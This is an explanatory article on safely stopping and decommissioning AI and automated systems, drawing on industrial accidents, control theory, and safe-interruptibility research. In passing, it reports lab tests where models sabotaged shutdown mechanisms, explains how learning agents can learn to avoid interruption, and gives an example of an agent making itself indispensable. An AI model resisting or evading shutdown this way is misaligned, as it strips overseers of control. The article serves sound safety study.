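# Shutting down and decommissioning AI systems in operation: hazards, safe procedures and exceptions

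## What stopping an AI system means, and how a stop can cause harm

Shutting down an AI system means ending its operation, temporarily or permanently. This is usually simple for a program that only answers questions, because the operator can close the service. It is harder for a system that moves machinery, makes payments or does work that other people rely on, because whatever the system was acting on continues without it. Stopping such a system can therefore cause harm, occasionally worse than the fault that prompted the stop.

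Cutting the power to a humanoid robot can injure people nearby. A factory robot arm stays bolted to the floor when it loses power, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds, and if one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", as the safety engineer Michele Silva put it in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* (2026). Pressing the emergency stop button on a walking humanoid may create a worse danger than the one that prompted the stop, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*.

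Manufacturers have begun to design humanoid robots to reduce the danger from falls. Neura Robotics, a German company, says that its 176-pound 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The designers may have had other reasons, but a kneeling robot has less far to fall. So far the danger is mostly a forecast, and makers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously hurt by a humanoid. ISO, the international standards body, is still drafting safety requirements for robots that need active control to stay upright.

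### Kinds of stop

The word "stop" covers several different acts. An immediate stop removes power or access at once, whatever the system is doing. A controlled stop follows a set sequence and keeps power or control on until the system reaches a safe state. In a safe state, neither the system nor whatever it was controlling poses an unreasonable risk. The definition includes what the system was controlling because stopping the system can leave that in a dangerous condition. When an autopilot switches itself off, for example, the aircraft is still in the air. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting dangerous machinery, recounts that the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect in March 2019 but let aircraft already flying continue to their soonest planned landing. The EU's AI Act also refers to a halt "in a safe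 state" but does not settle what counts as one.

Other terms describe how long a stop lasts and whom it affects. A suspension is a temporary stop, after which the system may return to service. Decommissioning is the planned, permanent removal of a system from service, along with its data, its credentials (the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems) and the processes that depend on it. Withdrawal ends users' access to a system or model, whether or not it still exists. On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from everyone after a US government order. The models still existed, and Anthropic had restored access by July 1, so the withdrawal turned out to be a suspension.

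An AI system's fallback is whatever takes over when the system stops, which may be a person, a simpler controller or a manual procedure. The handover is the transfer of control to the fallback. An operational exception is permission, given by a rule or a decision, for a system to keep running, wholly or partly, past the point where it would otherwise have to stop.

An operator who wants to stop an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through software tools with little supervision, also has to decide which part to stop. Perez distinguishes the model from the program around it. When a language model is told to send an email, it only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the email. The operator can therefore halt the agent by stopping that program, revoking its credentials or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. This prevents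 further actions but does not recall emails already sent or cancel jobs already scheduled on other machines.

### The three stop categories

Machine builders have long had terms for these choices. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them in plain terms. The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same scheme, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

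| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Kill the program and revoke its credentials immediately |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt under power, and then the power goes off | Finish or undo the current step, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on | Pause the program and leave its credentials valid |

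The standard covers machines, so its stop categories apply to software only by analogy. A category 0 stop is immediate. Categories 1 and 2 both begin with a controlled halt, but after a category 2 stop the machine can move again without anyone restoring the power.

In a category 0 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and move through space nobody expected it to enter. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path until it stands still. The extra time need not be long. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, gives about one second before the drives lose power. Yet Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm has exceeded a safety limit or when the safety-related parts of the control system have a fault. The reason seems to be that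 a faulty controller can't be relied on to carry out a controlled stop.

No stop category is best for every machine. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* bases the choice on a risk assessment of the particular machine. The one firm limit, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, is that categories 0 and 1 are for danger and category 2 is only for a change of operating mode, presumably because a machine with live drives can start up again. Even this limit does not suit every machine. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a mobile robot whose emergency stop halts the drive motors but keeps their torque on, so that the robot does not slide down a slope. This stop is much closer to category 2 than to category 0, and on a ramp it is clearly safer, unless the robot has brakes that hold without power.

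Escalators have two kinds of stop. A "glide stop" is used for ordinary halts. On the Washington metro, it brought the steps to rest within 60 inches so that riders did not pitch forward. The red button stops the steps at once and can injure people, which is acceptable when someone's clothing is already caught in the machinery.

### How a stop causes harm

A stop can do harm in at least seven ways, and a single stop can do several of them together.

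- Stored energy escapes: a chemical reactor loses its cooling along with its power, and heat builds up until the vessel bursts.
- Active control disappears: a walking robot topples.
- The stopped machine becomes an obstacle: a driverless car halts in a traffic lane.
- Tasks stay half done: a software agent has paid an invoice but not yet recorded the payment, so someone pays it again.
- A dependent service fails: a hospital switches off a tool and finds that nobody on the ward remembers the manual procedure.
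- Many units stop together: one order halts a whole fleet, including the spare units that would have filled the gap.
- Evidence disappears: cutting the power wipes the working memory that held the record of what the system was doing.

Some of these harms follow a stop much sooner than others. A robot falls within about a second. At Seveso in 1976 the harm came six and a half hours after the stop, and at Lac-Mégantic in 2013, one hour after. In both cases the people who had stopped the machine had good reason to think their job was over. Neither accident involved AI, but investigators have reconstructed both in far more detail than almost any AI incident.

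### Process plants

Switching off a chemical plant can stop its cooling, pressure relief and mixing all at once, while the reactions continue. Many industrial reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. The temperature holds as long as the cooling removes heat as fast as the reaction makes it. If the cooling fails, the reaction heats up and runs faster, which produces still more heat. Chemists call this a runaway reaction. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre illustrates it with a batch reactor at full temperature that loses its cooling, for example in a power failure.

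The Seveso accident in northern Italy began when workers ended their shift and shut down a chemical reactor before the batch was finished. According to *Seveso* (Hailwood, 2016), the ICMESA factory was making trichlorophenol, an ingredient for a disinfectant, in a 10,000-litre reactor. At high temperature a side reaction produces dioxin, which is extremely toxic, so safety depended on temperature control. The operating procedure allowed workers to stop at only two points: before distilling off any of the solvent, or after distilling off all of it and quenching the batch with a large excess of cold water. At 6 a.m. on Saturday 10 July 1976, they shut the reactor down with 15 percent of the solvent removed. They stopped the stirring and heating but did not cool the batch, and production ended for the weekend. Early that afternoon a safety disc burst, and the escaping cloud contaminated about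 1,800 hectares across four towns.

The trigger for the reaction went unexplained for some years. The batch was at 158 °C when the workers left it (elsewhere Hailwood gives a last known temperature of 185 °C), but the dangerous reaction starts only at about 220 °C. In 1981 the engineer T. G. Theofanous published an explanation based on the stirrer being off. The reactor was little more than a third full, and superheated steam had heated the bare walls above the liquid to about 300 °C. The walls radiated heat onto the liquid's surface. Because no stirrer was spreading that heat through the batch, a thin top layer could reach 220 to 230 °C and start the runaway.

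Nobody at the plant understood this mechanism in 1976. The written procedure would still have protected them, because both of its permitted stopping points left the batch much less sensitive to heat from the walls. This is a strong argument for defining safe stopping points in advance, because they can guard against dangers that no one has yet worked out. The reactor also vented straight into the open air. The authorities eventually evacuated 736 people. HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, an account by Britain's safety regulator, attributes no human deaths to the dioxin, but many people fell ill and thousands of animals died.

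A good shutdown sequence helps only if it runs to the end. At a Mitsui Chemicals plant in Japan in 2012, trouble with the steam supply led to an emergency shutdown. The automatic system replaced the air feed with nitrogen and switched to emergency cooling water, while the stirrer kept turning. About 70 minutes later, staff concluded that the temperature was not falling and released the interlock, which held these measures in place. This restored the normal cooling water but stopped the nitrogen and the stirrer. The upper part of the liquid, which had no cooling coil, slowly warmed while the lower part kept cooling. Somewhat more than an hour and a half later, the reactor burst, killing one person and injuring 21.

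A system can seem fully stopped when it isn't. In 2002 a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi exploded five weeks after its operators had shut it down, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*. They thought the column was isolated and on standby, but steam had been leaking through closed valves and heating the 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical still inside. The Board advises monitoring temperature and pressure in equipment on standby, and specifying when operators must empty it.

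The Board also cites a 2010 study in which half of the refining industry's process safety incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. This is decent evidence that transitions are dangerous, but it does not separate stopping from starting. The Board's most striking figure, that incidents occur five times as often as in normal operation, is for startups alone.

Plant designers specify a fixed shutdown sequence and several layers of protection. Operators react to alarms. If a reading crosses a threshold, an automatic system brings the plant to a defined safe state, and relief valves and containment handle anything that system fails to stop. Perez notes that in a common arrangement, losing power drives the process towards the safe state, so even a blackout produces something like a controlled stop.

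### Lac-Mégantic

Shutting down an idling diesel engine led to the Lac-Mégantic disaster, though few people would have called that engine a safety system. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs the night almost minute by minute, using data from a recorder on the lead locomotive that kept logging after the engine stopped.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a freight train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town. The train carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. To hold it, the engineer set seven hand brakes, which are mechanical and need no power, and left on the independent brakes, which are air brakes on the locomotives. Air brakes leak, so they hold only while a running engine drives a compressor to keep up the pressure. The engineer shut down four of the five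 locomotives and left the lead one running, although it was smoking heavily.

Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, and a test to confirm that they did. The engineer did the test with the independent brakes still on. The train stood still, so the test seemed to have succeeded.

Later that evening the lead locomotive caught fire. Following the railway's instructions, firefighters cut off its fuel at 23:58, which put the fire out, and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. They and a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives talked to the rail traffic controller and left. Within minutes the air pressure began to fall by roughly 1 pound per square inch a minute. At 00:58 the train started to roll. It reached 65 mph and at about 1:15 derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the oil caught fire and exploded, killing 47 people.

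The braking forces, in pounds, show how the margin disappeared.

| | Hand brakes | Independent brakes | Total | Needed to hold the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead locomotive running | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 | 146,700 |
| One hour after the shutdown | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 | 146,700 |

Several other devices could have held the train. The automatic brakes, which act on every car, come on only when pressure in the brake pipe drops by at least about 3 pounds per square inch a minute, and this leak was slower. A safety control in the cab usually applies the brakes when someone opens the breakers, but this locomotive was wired so that it did not. Two of the other locomotives could restart themselves when brake pressure fell, but the engineer did not know of the instruction to leave them running and had shut them down. The traffic controller knew that no engine was running but assumed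 that the hand brakes were enough. Nobody called an engineer back to start another locomotive, because of rest rules and because it would have delayed the morning departure.

The shutdown was not the only cause of the accident. The *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* lists 18 causes and contributing factors, and concludes that the train needed between 17 and 26 hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. The firefighters were also right to put out a fire on an oil train. But the running engine had a function that the people who switched it off did not know about, and an AI system that has been in service for years may well have such functions too. The brake test also shows that testing a fallback proves very little if the main system is still helping during the test.

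The danger continued after the derailment. The front locomotives had stopped on an uphill grade beyond the town centre. About ninety minutes later, as their wheels and brake shoes cooled and the hand brakes lost some of their grip, the locomotives rolled back towards the town centre. Canadian and US regulators responded to the accident largely with rules on how crews must secure a train once it has stopped.

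### Stopping at once or in order

Failing to stop a system can also cause harm, so these hazards are not a case against stopping. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes two ways a protective action can fail, using the example of a car airbag, which can go off when nobody needs it or fail to open in a crash. How bad either failure is depends on what the car is doing at the time. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

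Perez, who tells this story, also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, neither a person nor anything else stopped the system. The sample is skewed because stopping a system in time may prevent any harm that would be reported. Still, the result suggests that letting AI systems run too long is at least as real a problem as stopping them badly.

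The basic choice is between an immediate stop and a controlled, or orderly, one. A controlled stop lets the existing harm go on for a while and may do some harm of its own. An immediate stop is better only if

(harm rate of continued running × time the controlled stop takes) + harm of the controlled stop > harm of the immediate stop.

As an invented example, suppose that a faulty system does 2 units of harm a minute, that a controlled stop takes 10 minutes and itself adds 1 unit, and that an immediate stop causes 30. The controlled stop is better, because it results in 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 units of harm in total. If the system does 5 units of harm a minute, that total rises to 51 and the immediate stop is better. The two options are equal at 2.9 units a minute. At 5 units a minute, a quicker controlled stop would still be better than an immediate one if it took less than 5.8 minutes.

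Seveso is an easy case for the formula. Finishing the batch would have taken some weekend working hours and, with the operators at their posts, added little risk. Lac-Mégantic is harder. A fire on a locomotive coupled to an oil train has a high harm rate, and stopping the engine at once was probably correct. The error was on the other side of the comparison, because nobody at the scene knew what harm the stop would cause. That harm could still have been reduced, because the train stood still for an hour after the shutdown. In the Board's later trials, shutting down four locomotives and setting 18 hand brakes took about 17 minutes, so anyone who knew the train needed securing would have had time to do it.

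The formula leaves out a good deal. For one thing, the people who have to decide rarely know the harm rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that it is 1 unit a minute and a 20 percent chance that it is 10. The average is 2.8, so the controlled stop has an expected harm of 29 units and is slightly the better choice. But there is a 20 percent chance that it causes 101 units of harm. The average is not enough to decide whether to accept that risk, especially when the bad outcome is a death or other irreversible harm. Counting late deliveries and lost lives in the same units hides the difference between harm that can be reversed and harm that can't.

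The harm of waiting and the harm of an immediate stop also change over time. When a fire is growing, the harm of waiting is the sum over the whole stopping period, which may be far more than you would estimate from the first minute. The harm of an immediate stop is small when a robot is kneeling and large when it is in mid-stride, so waiting two seconds for a better posture may matter more than anything else in the calculation.

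When in doubt, an operator has a reason to start with a controlled stop: they can often still cut the power if things get worse, whereas the effects of an immediate stop may be irreversible. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a process interrupted partway through, as the Seveso batch was, can be in a worse state than it was at the start or would have been at the end.

A controlled stop also needs the system to carry it out. An ordinary machine needs working parts to do this, but a capable AI agent may also have to comply. Perez reviews laboratory tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If an operator has grounds to doubt that an agent will follow the sequence, the harm rate for the ten minutes in the example has to include what the agent could do with the access it still has.

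## Designing a system so that it can always be stopped safely

The choice between an immediate and a controlled stop matters only while at least one of them is still safe. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and 20 metres from a wall may already be too close to stop safely. Engineers therefore restrict the system much earlier, allowing it to act only if a safe stop will still be available afterwards.

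### The stop-safe set

The states from which a safe stop is available form the stop-safe set. A state belongs to it if a given stop manoeuvre, started there, reaches a safe state without passing through a hazard, for all disturbances within stated bounds. A disturbance is anything the system does not control, such as wind, a slope or the movements of other traffic. In symbols, the set is

K = {x : for every disturbance in W, the manoeuvre started at x reaches S and never enters H},

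where W is the range of disturbances, S the safe states and H the hazards. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define a "recoverable set" in nearly the same way, with a fixed time limit for the manoeuvre but no disturbances.

Each stopping manoeuvre has its own stop-safe set, which contains the states from which that manoeuvre is safe. A car halfway across a railway line is in the set for "clear the tracks, then halt" but not in the set for "halt now". Calling a system safely stoppable therefore means little unless the manoeuvre is specified. If the operator has only a power switch, the relevant set contains only the states from which cutting the power is safe.

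Braking gives the simplest example. Suppose a car needs 0.5 seconds to react and then slows at 3 m/s². At speed v it needs a clear distance of at least

0.5v + v² / (2 × 3).

At 15 m/s this is 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres. The car's sensors must also detect whether the road is clear over that distance, so if they reach only 30 metres, the rule limits the car to 12 m/s, even on an empty road.

### Why checking each step is enough

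Suppose the system starts in the stop-safe set and checks every action before taking it. An action passes if, for all disturbances within the bounds, the step avoids every hazard and ends in the stop-safe set. At each step, the action being checked either passes or fails.

- Some action passes. The system takes it and is still in the set one step later.
- No action passes. The system carries out the stop manoeuvre, which is safe because the system is in the set now. It also stays in the set while stopping: if a disturbance could spoil the stop from a halfway point, it could have spoiled the stop from the beginning, and the starting state would not have been in the set.

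Either way, a step that begins in the set ends in it, so by induction the system never leaves. Suppose the car is doing 15 m/s, needs 45 metres to stop, and has 60 metres clear. It checks every half second whether it can keep driving. After one more half second it has 52.5 metres left, and after two it has 45. A third would leave only 37.5, so the car starts to stop and uses all of the remaining 45 metres.

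The proof does not depend on how the system comes up with its actions, so they can come from a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the check is sound. But the proof has several premises that can fail.

The model may be wrong. If the road is wet and the car slows at only 2 m/s², it needs almost 64 metres to stop. It starts braking 45 metres from the obstacle, so it is still moving at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) when it hits. Designers can allow for some of this error in the bounds. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves, for a model with pitch, horizontal speed and altitude, that a backup controller keeps the craft within a safe set for every parameter value in a stated range. The proof does not apply if the true value lies outside that range.

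A disturbance may also exceed the bounds assumed in the design, as when a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the states from which no control can prevent failure the inevitable failure set. A planner can prevent the failure only if it detects the problem before the vehicle enters that set. Assuming wider bounds helps, but it shrinks the stop-safe set. A robot that plans for the worst possible behaviour from everyone around it may find no safe action and stand still, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

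Finally, the stop mechanism may fail. The induction depends on the system always being able to carry out the stop manoeuvre, so a brake fault removes the guarantee at once. The guarantee is also lost if a controlled stop requires an AI agent's cooperation and the agent does not cooperate.

### The same rule in terms of time

For many processes it is easier to measure time than distance. The rule then becomes

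detection time + decision time + transition time < time until the process becomes dangerous.

Securing the train at Lac-Mégantic would have taken about 17 minutes. That left about 43 minutes of the hour before the train rolled to detect the problem and decide what to do, but nobody detected it.

Chemical plants often have less time. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (Tantawy, Erradi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test system built around a simulated reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Its hazard table lists ten or more deaths from overheating and no independent layer of protection besides the safety system. The safety system therefore has a temperature sensor separate from the one used for normal control, and shuts the reactor's inlet and outlet valves when the reading is too high. In an invented example, such a reactor becomes dangerous 60 seconds after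 losing its cooling, detection takes 10 seconds and the valves take 15 to close. This leaves 35 seconds for the decision, which is plenty for an automatic system but very little for a person who first has to work out what the alarm means.

The time version can be too strict. With 45 metres clear, the car would reach the obstacle in 3 seconds at constant speed, but stopping takes 5.5 seconds. The car still stops in time because it slows as soon as braking begins, so it takes longer to cover the distance. The inequality fits best where the transition helps only once it is complete, such as starting a backup pump.

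### Planning with a stop in reserve

A driverless car can't calculate its whole stop-safe set in traffic, because there are too many variables. Fail-safe motion planning avoids that calculation by keeping one verified stop ready at all times. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each plan has an intended part, which covers the next planning interval, and a fail-safe part, which leads from there to a safe state. If the plan fails verification, the planner shifts the intended acceleration towards the fail-safe one and tries again. If nothing passes, the car follows the fail-safe part of its last verified plan.

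The verification has to allow for other traffic. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a system in which every component that proposes a behaviour supplies both a normal and a fail-safe trajectory. A verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory does not overlap any space that other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions. An earlier method by Pek and Althoff, which Zheng and colleagues review, checks while the car is driving that it can reach a safe state within a limited time. This takes much less computation than finding the full set, but it relies on other road users behaving as modelled, for example by obeying traffic rules. If they don't, the fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision.

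Designers also have to decide how abrupt the reserve stop should be. If the car in the example were set to brake at 6 m/s², it would need only about 26 metres to stop, so it would have to interrupt its normal driving less often. But each stop would be much rougher for the passengers.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to a whole controller. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system while a monitor tracks the system's state. If the state gets too close to the limits of what a simple, verified controller can handle, the simple controller takes over. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between the two controllers.

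This approach is attractive for AI systems, which are hard to verify and change often. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) applies it to the motion planner of an autonomous race car. The planner has no safety rating, but a supervisor built to ASIL D, the strictest level in the car industry's functional safety standard, checks its output while the car is driving. A monitor may need to check more than the output. The safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour, along with recovery actions.

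The monitor has to switch early enough, and it must not share the faults of the controller it checks. If both use the same broken sensor, the monitor may not detect the problem. This is presumably why the standard that Tantawy and colleagues follow requires safety functions to be independent of ordinary control.

### Backup control barrier functions

A sudden switch can be disruptive, and some newer methods intervene gradually. A backup control barrier function gives each state a number, h, which is the smallest safety margin that would occur if the backup manoeuvre began now. With 60 metres of clear road, h for the car is 15 metres, the distance left over after a full stop. (The complete definition also requires the manoeuvre to end in a known safe set.) The filter changes the controller's command as little as possible while ensuring that

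rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that grows with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but it has to stop shrinking as it runs out.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a variant of this method on a modified F-16 fighter. Their system mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

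command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

The weight λ is close to 0 when h is large and reaches 1 when h is zero. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The team ran 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, and in many of the tests the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the system had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly first above that range and then below it.

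The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g. This was a mild form of the wrong-model problem, since the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude floor because the designers chose to leave the pilot some control there.

These results are impressive for a method that researchers had previously studied for fixed-wing aircraft only in theory and simulation. But even if the tests count as independent trials, 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19 percent (at 95 percent confidence). A human, not an AI, flew the aircraft in every test, and Singletary runs a company that develops such safety systems. In earlier work, the method halted a small drone from over 100 km/h before it crossed a boundary.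 The backup manoeuvre in that case was an actual stop.

Keeping a backup manoeuvre available can have significant drawbacks. Kim and colleagues compared three filters in a simulated corridor, where a robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre was to hide in a pocket at the side. They averaged the results over five trials.

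| Filter | How it uses the backup | Time under the normal controller | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | Keeps the robot in states from which the backup works immediately | 28.8% | No |
| Model predictive shielding | Checks that the backup will work after one more step | 55.3% | No |
| gatekeeper | Looks up to 10 seconds ahead for a later moment to switch | 87.5% | Yes |

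The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass and then left, because this filter could verify a longer stretch of normal driving followed by a safe retreat.

However, gatekeeper achieves this by relaxing the design rule. It can let the robot pass through states where starting the backup manoeuvre immediately would fail, as long as the planned route through them is safe. This is fine for avoiding collisions, but if a person presses the stop button while the robot is in one of these states, it may have no safe way to stop. A designer who wants a stop to be available at every moment has to accept the stricter filters or find a better backup manoeuvre.

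### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going to a safe state, usually by stopping. A lift that clamps itself to its rails when the cable breaks is fail-safe. The locomotive brakes at Lac-Mégantic were not, because they released as they lost pressure. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, at least for a while, because it cannot stop safely right away. The flight controls of an airliner are the standard example.

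Many systems need some parts to keep working so that the rest can stop safely. A driverless car with a fault can usually stop, but it must still steer and brake until it reaches a minimal risk condition, such as standing on the hard shoulder. Its brakes and steering must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working despite a fault, until the car has stopped. For example, Zheng and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot has redundant braking and steering. They also describe a "Blind Safe Stop", which brings a car to rest after a power blackout using only wheel-speed and steering sensors.

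Redundancy also affects the stop-safe set. Suppose the car in the example has two brake circuits and can slow at only 2 m/s² when one fails. To be able to stop safely after such a failure, it needs about 64 metres of clear road ahead at 15 m/s, even while both circuits are working. Spare parts add cost and weight, and the logic that selects between them can fail too.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

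Interruptions can change the behaviour of a system that learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching them from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so going outside earns it only 0.5 on average. This gives it a reason to stay indoors, even though its owners would rather it went out.

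A learning agent may likewise come to avoid situations in which people can stop it. In another of their examples, one action always earns a reward of 0.9, while a second earns 1 but leads to a state where an operator may interrupt the agent. Each future reward counts half as much as the one before it, so the first action is worth 1.8 and the second, without interruptions, is worth 2. If at least half of the attempted interruptions take effect, the second is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that treats interruptions as part of its task will therefore choose the first action, and the operator will never have a chance to interrupt it.

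Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though no one would interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action next:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action).

Here α is the learning rate and γ discounts future rewards. Q-learning is safely interruptible because this formula does not depend on which action the agent takes next, even if the operator forces it. Sarsa, a similar method, is not safely interruptible because it uses the value of the action actually taken next, including a forced one. It becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own uninterrupted policy.

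The proof requires the agent to keep exploring so that it learns properly, which means that at first it must sometimes ignore the stop button. Under one of the schedules in the paper, an agent could ignore about one press in 7 after a thousand steps and one in 14 after a million. The share tends to zero, but no one would accept these figures for an emergency stop. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover settings where irreversible accidents can happen. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which developers mostly use to train language-model agents, can be made safely interruptible.

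*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning together. It points out that any policy can be made interruptible, and that the hard part is preventing the interruptions from changing what the agents learn.

None of this makes the interruption itself safe, because the theorem holds for any behaviour the operator imposes, including a harmful one. Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled stops for later work. When a stop is scheduled, an agent with advance notice should arrange its current tasks so that the stop does little damage.

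### When shutdown benefits people

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask when the ability to shut an agent down benefits the person in charge. They measure outcomes by that person's expected utility, with zero as neutral, and set three conditions.

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
- Vigilance: the person asks whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue is worse than shutting it down.
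- Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least zero.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the result is not harmful on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. The expected result is therefore at least as good as that of always shutting down, which has an expected value of zero or more when the caution condition holds.

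Without caution, an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. In an invented example, an agent does 5 units of harm if it keeps running, but so much now depends on it that shutting it down would do 50. A vigilant person lets it run. The agent hasn't disobeyed anyone, yet the person is worse off than if the agent had never started. To meet the third condition, an agent must avoid creating situations in which shutdown does harm.

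Caution is similar to the design rule for the stop-safe set, but weaker, because it applies only to the average outcome. An agent still counts as cautious if shutting it down brings a benefit of 1 unit in 99 cases out of 100 and a loss of 50 units in the remaining case. The stop-safe set would exclude the states that lead to that loss if the disturbances that cause it were within the bounds.

These results differ in what they assume about the off state.

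| Result | Is the off state safe? |
|---|---|
| Induction for the stop-safe set | Assumed: the final states are safe and the system can stay in them |
| Backup filters (Kim and colleagues, Singletary and colleagues) | Assumed only for a safe set in which a working controller keeps the system, so the power may have to stay on |
| Safe interruptibility (Orseau and Armstrong) | Neither assumed nor proved |
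| Benefit from obedience, vigilance and caution (Carey and Everitt) | Required on average, as the condition of caution |
| Utility indifference, which pays an agent so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown | Assumed on average, whatever the agent does, in Carey and Everitt's proof that the method works |
| Carey and Everitt's own algorithm | Imposed on average, as a limit on what the agent may do |

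Carey and Everitt's algorithm is the most direct solution, but it requires knowing what the person values. As they acknowledge, a designer who knew that could simply build an agent to pursue those values. It may be more practical to reward agents for keeping their effects small or reversible, which does not require a full account of anyone's values. Even then, switching an agent off directly may not be safe. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system in charge of an electricity network, and suggest that an agent should ideally return control to its user as it shuts down.

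## Driverless vehicles that stop in traffic

Unlike an electricity network, a car can stop safely if it is in a suitable place. A driverless car that fails in traffic must first reach such a place, using whatever sensors, steering and brakes still work. Some robotaxis (driverless taxis) have instead stopped in junctions, in front of ambulances and in the middle lane of elevated roads, sometimes because their software was working as its designers intended.

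### From fault to standstill

Engineers take most of their terms from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation. A level 3 system drives by itself but relies on a person who can take over on request. A level 4 system must also be able to handle its own failures. Both work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they were designed for.

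1. The software detects a fault, or detects that the car is leaving its operational design domain.
2. A level 3 system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A level 4 car has no need of a driver, but it may contact a remote helper.
3. If nobody resolves the problem, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, which may be anything from braking in a straight line to driving back to the depot.
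4. The car reaches a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

A remote assistant only advises the car, which still does all the driving. The assistant might draw a path around roadworks or confirm that the object ahead is an empty bag. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes the car in real time.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres. In a straight stop the car only brakes, and in an in-lane stop it also steers to stay in its lane. The car should aim for the safest achievable stop rather than just brake hard to stop as quickly as possible. It may break traffic rules during the manoeuvre, for instance by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system can't return to normal driving by itself. A pause while the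 system can still drive does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Some failures disable the driving system completely. SAE International uses a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a function of the vehicle itself that then brings it to a controlled stop in its current path.

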